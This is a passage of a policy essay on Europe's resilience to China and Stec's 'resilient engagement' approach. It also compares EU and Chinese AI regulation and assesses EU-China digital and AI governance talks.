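Stec and his MERICS colleague Helena Legarda led the Europe-China Resilience Audit, which attempts to compare how vulnerable European countries are to China and how well they cope. MERICS defines resilience as "the ability to manage risks without compromising long-term development". The audit began with 98 indicators covering the economy, security, politics and society. The 2026 update has 52 and covers eleven countries: Czechia, France, Germany, Hungary, Italy, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Experts from each country reviewed the written profiles that accompany the numbers.

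The audit's most useful technology finding concerns Czechia, where Huawei accounted for roughly 67 percent of 5G infrastructure in 2024, the highest share among the countries compared. An EU list of high-risk suppliers that included Huawei would presumably affect Czech operators more than most. But Czechia also has some of the strictest foreign investment screening in the audit. A single overall score would hide that a country can be very exposed in one area and well defended in another.

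The indicators have limits even when the data are good. Import totals count goods by price, so they can understate dependence on a cheap component whose absence would stop a production line. MERICS notes that France has acute dependencies in electrical equipment and in the active substances for medicines, even though its imports from China and Hong Kong equal only 2.29 percent of GDP, compared with 12.65 percent for the Czech Republic. An index also cannot predict what a government will do when China threatens it, since that depends on elections and on whose exports Beijing targets. Comparisons over time need care because nearly half the indicators have gone since the launch.

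### The technology China still buys

China also depends on European technology. An unsigned item in the July issue is about Huawei's "Tau Scaling Law", a plan to improve chips by shortening the time that signals take to travel between transistors instead of relying mainly on smaller transistors. MERICS judged that the plan repackages techniques the industry already uses. Huawei hopes to reach the 1.4-nanometre class of chips by 2031 without extreme ultraviolet lithography, an advanced chip-printing technology that only the Dutch company ASML supplies. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC expects to start production at that level in 2028. MERICS inferred from Huawei's timetable that the company does not expect to get ASML's best machines before 2031, and urged the EU to reform its export controls and strengthen its planned Chips Act 2.0.

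This advice and the unsigned item on the Commission's economic security plans in the January issue are MERICS's, not Stec's. MERICS acknowledges that using export controls may reduce Europe's leverage, because they give Chinese companies a reason to design around European technology.

Not all European governments treat their technology as leverage. France has been among the loudest advocates of a tougher EU line, yet according to the audit it was China's third-largest supplier of military-related equipment in 2021–25, behind Russia and Ukraine, with products such as aircraft and ship engines. In 2025 it also authorised export licences worth up to 8.5 billion euros for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. MERICS counts this as a technology-transfer risk. The measures on Stec's July list mainly concern what Europe buys and whom it lets in, and would do little to reduce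 that risk.

### The October summit and the case for pressure

Stec wrote in July that the EU was expected to decide on its new tools at the European Council in October. The leaders met on 15 and 16 October and approved the hybrid deal but considered it insufficient, Eyal reports. Instead of deciding on new trade defence tools, they told the Commission to develop them "without delay". The most drastic tool would be the "kill switch" that Merz and Macron had requested, which would let the Commission impose tariffs or quotas, or block goods, at very short notice. A sudden surge of imports could trigger it, as could coercion such as a cut-off of critical raw materials. Two days after the summit there was still no legal text, agreed scope or defined trigger, and Eyal expected the Commission's proposals by the end of the year.

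Even so, this was a step beyond June, when the European Council (2026) said in its conclusions only that leaders had held a "strategic debate" on the imbalances. Agence Europe reported in *European leaders make slow progress towards a common position on China* that the leaders had agreed in that discussion to combine dialogue with stronger tools while avoiding a logic of confrontation. On 21 October von der Leyen told the European Parliament that she would also propose an instrument to restrict access to the single market more quickly (Ma (2026), in *Von der Leyen's threat of tougher trade curbs on China*).

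Germany's change of course made much of the difference. In the Polish analysis *Niemiecki zwrot w polityce wobec Chin* (OSW, 2026), Maciej Kalwasiński and Aleksandra Kozaczyńska point out that Germany had blocked protectionist proposals from Paris for years. They think success now depends on whether support among the member states lasts, because Beijing will try to weaken it with painful retaliation or selective concessions.

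Some European governments doubt that the pressure is worth the risk. In June Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, said that Europe needed friends and balanced relations, and sources in his office argued that the existing tools were good enough and that there was "no magic instrument" (Ara's *European leaders blame Sánchez for the regularization of immigrants*). At that summit EU leaders collectively warned against a rupture with China and wanted to weigh the consequences of any action (Pandiello 2026, *EU leaders call for new trade tools as China imbalance concerns grow*). They had reason to be cautious. In July China put 14 European entities under export controls on dual-use goods, and Eyal thinks a trade war would be almost inevitable if the Commission gained the kill switch. Stec doesn't estimate what retaliation would cost, so he can't show that these governments are too cautious. His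 best answer to them is that waiting also does harm, since Chinese exports to the EU grew by a further 25 percent in the first eight months of 2026.

Steven Everts, who directs the EU Institute for Security Studies (EUISS), also favours an assertive policy but is more confident about Europe's position. In *Europeans don't need to be afraid of China* (EUISS, 2026), he writes that China's official growth rate is 4.5 percent, but that analysts in China privately put it below 3 percent and people in finance say borrowers are not repaying roughly one loan in five. The private remarks, which he heard on a visit, are hard to check. If they are roughly right, Europe has more leverage than Stec's urgent tone suggests, although Stec too says that Beijing needs access to the European market to offset its overproduction. But a weak Chinese economy could also make the dispute more difficult to resolve,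 because if Chinese households and companies are buying less, factories need foreign customers more, and Beijing would find it harder to give Europe what it wants.

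## Talking to China, and the rules for AI

Resilient engagement is Stec's term for keeping up talks with China while limiting the risks that the talks themselves create. On the MERICS podcast recorded in January 2026, he called it "a diplomatic de-risking, but not diplomatic decoupling". His *Resilient engagement playbook* had set out the idea for European governments in late 2025, when China's licensing rules were making it hard for European companies to get rare earths. The Dutch government had also taken control of the chipmaker Nexperia from its Chinese owner, and the dispute threatened European car production. Macron, Merz and the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, were all expected in China within months.

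### Why talk at all?

Stec's first reason for talking to China is crisis management. He thinks talks about rare earths softened the shock of China's export controls. He also mentions a 2025 incident in the Red Sea in which a Chinese warship allegedly aimed a laser at a German aircraft. This reason holds even when relations are terrible, since neither side gains if an accident turns into a conflict.

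Stec also argues that China matters too much to leave out of work on global problems such as climate change, health and the regulation of AI. He admits that China is often not a constructive partner for the EU, but its choices will affect European interests anyway. That is a good reason to talk to China, though it gives little idea of what Europe can expect to gain.

Finally, high-level meetings give Europeans a rare chance to "puncture the party state's echo chamber" by showing resolve and correcting Beijing's misreadings of Europe. Corrections will help only if Beijing really misreads Europe and isn't just bargaining, but showing resolve could have some effect either way.

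### The risks and the safeguards

Stec thinks careless talks can leave Europe worse off than no talks. They can divide Europe, because a rush of visits makes it easier for China to play European leaders off against one another. He said so many leaders were travelling to Beijing in early 2026 that Chinese media described them as queuing at the door. Talks can also delay action, because a government with an important visit coming up may put off a measure that would annoy its hosts. In November 2023, Stec called China's approach "strategic stalling", meaning that Beijing used rhetoric and symbolic gestures to slow de-risking while conceding little.

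Stec has the best numbers on a third danger, that Beijing will control the public account of a meeting. *How Europe is throwing the strategic communication game with China* reports a MERICS analysis of the official summaries that governments issued after leaders' meetings from 2019 to 2024. European governments matched fewer than 40 percent of China's English summaries with an English text of their own, and the European texts were on average 40 percent shorter. Journalists and other European governments may then rely on the Chinese version. The count leaves out summaries in German or Polish, which may matter more to voters in Germany and Poland. It also does not measure what readers believe.

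Beijing may also fail to keep its promises. In 2021 the EU and China agreed to protect 100 of each other's regional food and drink products from imitation, but Stec says Chinese law still lacks adequate provisions for taking imitators to court. He also cites Italy's vague agreement to join the Belt and Road Initiative, which Rome declined to renew in 2023 after disappointing results.

The playbook groups its safeguards under the words "safe", "smart" and "selective", but it is easier to see what they do by matching them to the risks:

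- To limit division, governments should keep to the agreed EU line and coordinate with other European capitals.
- To prevent delay, they should make sure that a visit has little or no effect on the defensive measures they already plan.
- To keep control of the public account, they should announce their purpose in advance and publish their own version immediately afterwards.
- To guard against broken promises, they should tie cooperation to deadlines and results that outsiders can verify, and include "snap-back" clauses that let them suspend part of an agreement if China underdelivers.

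A European government can do most of this alone and fairly cheaply. Snap-back clauses are harder, because Beijing has to accept them, and Stec doesn't say what Europe would offer in return. Under the playbook, governments should also define a clear purpose for each meeting, but sharing information and testing China's reactions both count as purposes, so almost any meeting would qualify. Stec was stricter in November 2023, when he advised the EU to be wary of new dialogues without a clear objective and to look for achievable technical gains.

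### What Stec has said about AI

Stec has said very little about AI. In the podcast, he lists "regulating technologies like AI" among the global challenges that involve China, and adds that the two sides disagree on a number of them. The playbook has a similar list. It also mentions the joint statement on AI governance that France and China issued in May 2024, but Stec doesn't assess the statement.

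Stec does not appear to have published a view on the EU AI Act, China's rules for generative AI or China's AI diplomacy. His framework can be applied to all three, but the conclusions that follow are not his.

MERICS's AI specialists have gone further than Stec. In a November 2023 MERICS report, Rebecca Arcesati, Wendy Chang, Antonia Hmaidi and Kai von Carnap described China and Europe as "deeply entangled" in AI research. They acknowledged that AI's military uses, US–China rivalry and the Communist Party's use of AI to strengthen its rule overshadow cooperation. But they thought that broadly severing ties was unrealistic, and that governments should therefore help preserve safe and ethical collaboration. In a chapter for a 2025 collection by EU & China Think-Tank Exchanges, Arcesati proposed "a pragmatic approach" to cooperation on governing frontier AI (the most advanced models). These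 positions are compatible with resilient engagement, but the four specialists reached theirs by studying AI, which Stec mentions only in passing.

### Two ways to regulate AI

The EU AI Act is one law for almost every sector, with stricter rules for riskier uses. It bans a few practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and sets demanding requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help companies decide whom to hire. Chatbots and synthetic content mainly face transparency rules, and most other systems face few obligations or none. General-purpose models, which can perform many tasks, have separate rules. The Act doesn't cover military or national security uses.

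China has no single equivalent. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, it combines national plans, technical standards and existing laws with separate rules for particular applications. The main ones cover recommendation algorithms (in force since 2022), "deep synthesis", meaning synthetic or altered media (2023), and generative AI services offered to the public (2023). Sajduk and Dziwisz (2024), in *Comparative Analysis of AI Development Strategies*, call this approach "vertical" and find that national security concerns heavily influence it.

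China's generative AI rules combine safety requirements with control of information. They require providers to respect privacy and intellectual property and to prevent discrimination, much as European law does. They also require content to reflect "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert state power. Providers of services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms.

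The two systems can therefore treat the same product very differently. A company's internal tool for ranking job applicants is normally high-risk in the EU, but it would probably fall outside China's generative AI rules because it isn't offered to the public. A public chatbot that calls for an end to Communist Party rule would break the Chinese rules, but the AI Act doesn't prohibit chatbots from expressing that opinion.

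The AI Act also differs from most of the measures Stec writes about because it applies equally to Chinese, American and European providers. In November 2023 he cited the EU's "country-agnostic" policies as a reason for China to find Europe predictable, and the AI Act fits that description well. The proposed list of high-risk suppliers fits it less well because it would judge vendors by their ties to a foreign state. A Chinese AI system could comply with the AI Act and still raise security concerns about its provider's ties to the Chinese state.

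The EU has also postponed some of the Act's central requirements. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. It also lets the Commission limit some of the Act's requirements where product safety laws already give equivalent protection, which makes the European system slightly less uniform. The main dates are now as follows, based on the regulation and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

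| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans on harmful practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Obligations for new general-purpose models; older models have until 2 August 2027 |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remaining rules, including transparency obligations |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on certain AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent; a deadline for older systems to mark synthetic content |
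| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for high-risk uses such as hiring and policing, originally due in August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI in products that EU safety laws cover, originally due in August 2027 |

The Luxembourg business federation FEDIL warned its members not to mistake the postponement for a general slowdown, because the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, gained its full powers of investigation and enforcement in August 2026. Still, European officials are presenting the Act to China as a model before its requirements for high-risk systems have taken effect.

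### The digital dialogue of September 2023

An earlier meeting, the second EU–China High-level Digital Dialogue, offers a test of Stec's framework. Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, and Zhang Guoqing, a Chinese vice premier, chaired it in Beijing on 18 September 2023, three years after the first.

According to the Commission's press release, the EU side described its progress on the AI Act, then still a proposal, and stressed that uses of AI must respect human rights "in the light of recent UN reports". Jourová was more direct in public, saying she had raised a UN report on the use of AI against human rights in Xinjiang, according to the Italian news agency ANSA (2023). She also argued that the "extreme risks" of AI required global governance, and therefore talks with China, even though the EU's and China's approaches were far apart.

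On AI, the two sides agreed only to contribute to a process that UN secretary-general António Guterres had already begun. He had already promised an advisory body on AI, so the dialogue deserves little credit for it. The body published its final report a year later.

The talks about data produced more. European companies had complained that Chinese law made it hard to use their own industrial data from China. In August 2024 the EU and China set up a channel to discuss transfers of non-personal data. Agence Europe's *EU and China launch new communication mechanism on transfers of non-personal data* traces the channel to the digital dialogue and a parallel economic one in 2023. The two sides met again in July 2025, and SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, reported that "positive progress" was noted at the meeting.

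*Economic Security and Digital Trade* (2026), an analysis by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), finds that the channel has not yet brought "measurable and commercially meaningful improvements", and that pilot free-trade zones and other exceptions leave the core of China's data law unchanged. Stec wrote in November 2023 that the digital dialogue had already achieved progress on data rules. That was true of the negotiations, but European companies have seen little benefit since.

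The risk to the public account was clear in Xinhua's coverage of the meeting. *Chinese vice premier stresses high-level opening up in digital area* (2023), a report by the Chinese state news agency, emphasised "broad common interests" and reported Jourová as praising the prospects for cooperation. It did not mention human rights or de-risking, which the Commission had raised. Anyone who read only Xinhua would have thought the meeting much friendlier than it was. But the Commission published a detailed English account the same day, a practice Stec later recommended, so journalists could compare the two.

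There is also some evidence of broken promises. The EU and China agreed to resume a lower-level dialogue on information and communication technologies, which had not met since 2020. The Swedish board writes that it still has not met, but the board relies on the Commission's 2023 release for its account of these dialogues and may have missed a later, unpublicized meeting.

There is less evidence of the other two risks. The talks don't seem to have delayed European action, because the Commission had announced its investigation into subsidies for Chinese electric cars five days earlier and the EU reached political agreement on the AI Act that December. The dialogue didn't visibly divide Europe either, since the Commission spoke for the whole EU. Member states' separate talks with China posed a greater risk of division. Ghiretti and Abigaël Vasselier, writing for MERICS that week, noted that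 France, Italy, Denmark and Germany were all holding such talks.

Stec's framework works fairly well here as a checklist, but it is less useful for deciding whether the AI discussion was worth having. The data talks had a practical aim and led a year later to a channel for pursuing it, though companies have gained little so far. The AI talks were mostly an exchange of positions. They fail his 2023 test of having a clear objective but pass the later test in the playbook, which treats exchanging information as enough.

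### China's plans for global AI governance

A month after the dialogue, Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative. It called for risk-based testing of AI systems and a larger voice for developing countries, and supported discussion of an international AI body under the UN. It also insisted on respect for national sovereignty and opposed "exclusive groups" that hold back other countries' AI. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on helping developing countries build up their AI capabilities. A year later Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, and China offered Shanghai as a possible headquarters. Xi spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. In a comment for MERICS, Arcesati called it a "rare public speech on AI".

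The EU can easily support parts of this, such as UN discussions and help for poorer countries. But a rule against exclusive groups could be used against the G7's Hiroshima Process on AI, in which the EU takes part, or against European limits on exports of chipmaking machines. And if sovereignty means that each state alone decides how to use AI at home, the EU would find it harder to object to surveillance in Xinjiang.

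Tom Abram, a researcher at the Foundation for Strategic Research in Paris, still argues for cooperation in ISDP's *Why we should cooperate with China on AI regulation* (2026). He sees the EU and China converging on technical safety and the labelling of AI content but diverging over the authority of the state. The Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, is more ambitious. In its chapter in the EU & China Think-Tank Exchanges collection, it links AI governance to data and calls for "fair and cooperative frameworks" for moving data across borders.

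The record on data since 2023 casts doubt on the Chinese proposal. The Swedish board considers meaningful convergence unlikely, because China's rules put state control first and oblige companies to assist its intelligence services. It recommends that the EU manage the differences and build closer digital ties with partners it trusts. An article in Agenda Pública, a Spanish policy magazine, argues more broadly that the European and Chinese approaches to AI only appear compatible, and that officials tend not to mention the differences in public because they want to preserve cooperation. The first difference it names is social control, since AI can greatly expand surveillance and predictive policing in a society that the state already watches closely.

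A strong objection to joint principles is that Beijing can quote their broad wording as European approval. France and China, for example, based their 2024 statement on "the principle of AI for the common good", a phrase that could cover both a cancer-screening tool and a predictive policing system.

This objection is weaker against Abram's narrower proposal. Both sides already require labels on much AI-generated content, and compatible technical formats would make fakes easier to detect when they cross borders. Europeans could check compliance by sampling what Chinese services publish, so an agreement on labels could meet the playbook's requirement for verifiable results. The agreement would still need limits, because labels that identify the service or user behind a post could help Chinese censors as well as European readers.

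Cooperation on the safety of advanced models has more to offer, since a serious accident could harm both sides. But it is harder to verify than car exports, which an inspector can count, because a government can hide what a model can do or how its army uses it. Shared testing methods might also help the other side's military. Exchanging warnings about accidents and dangerous failures would require less trust, and Stec's argument for crisis management supports such an exchange better than his brief remarks on AI do. Europe would benefit from a timely warning even if it never agreed with China on how a state may use AI.
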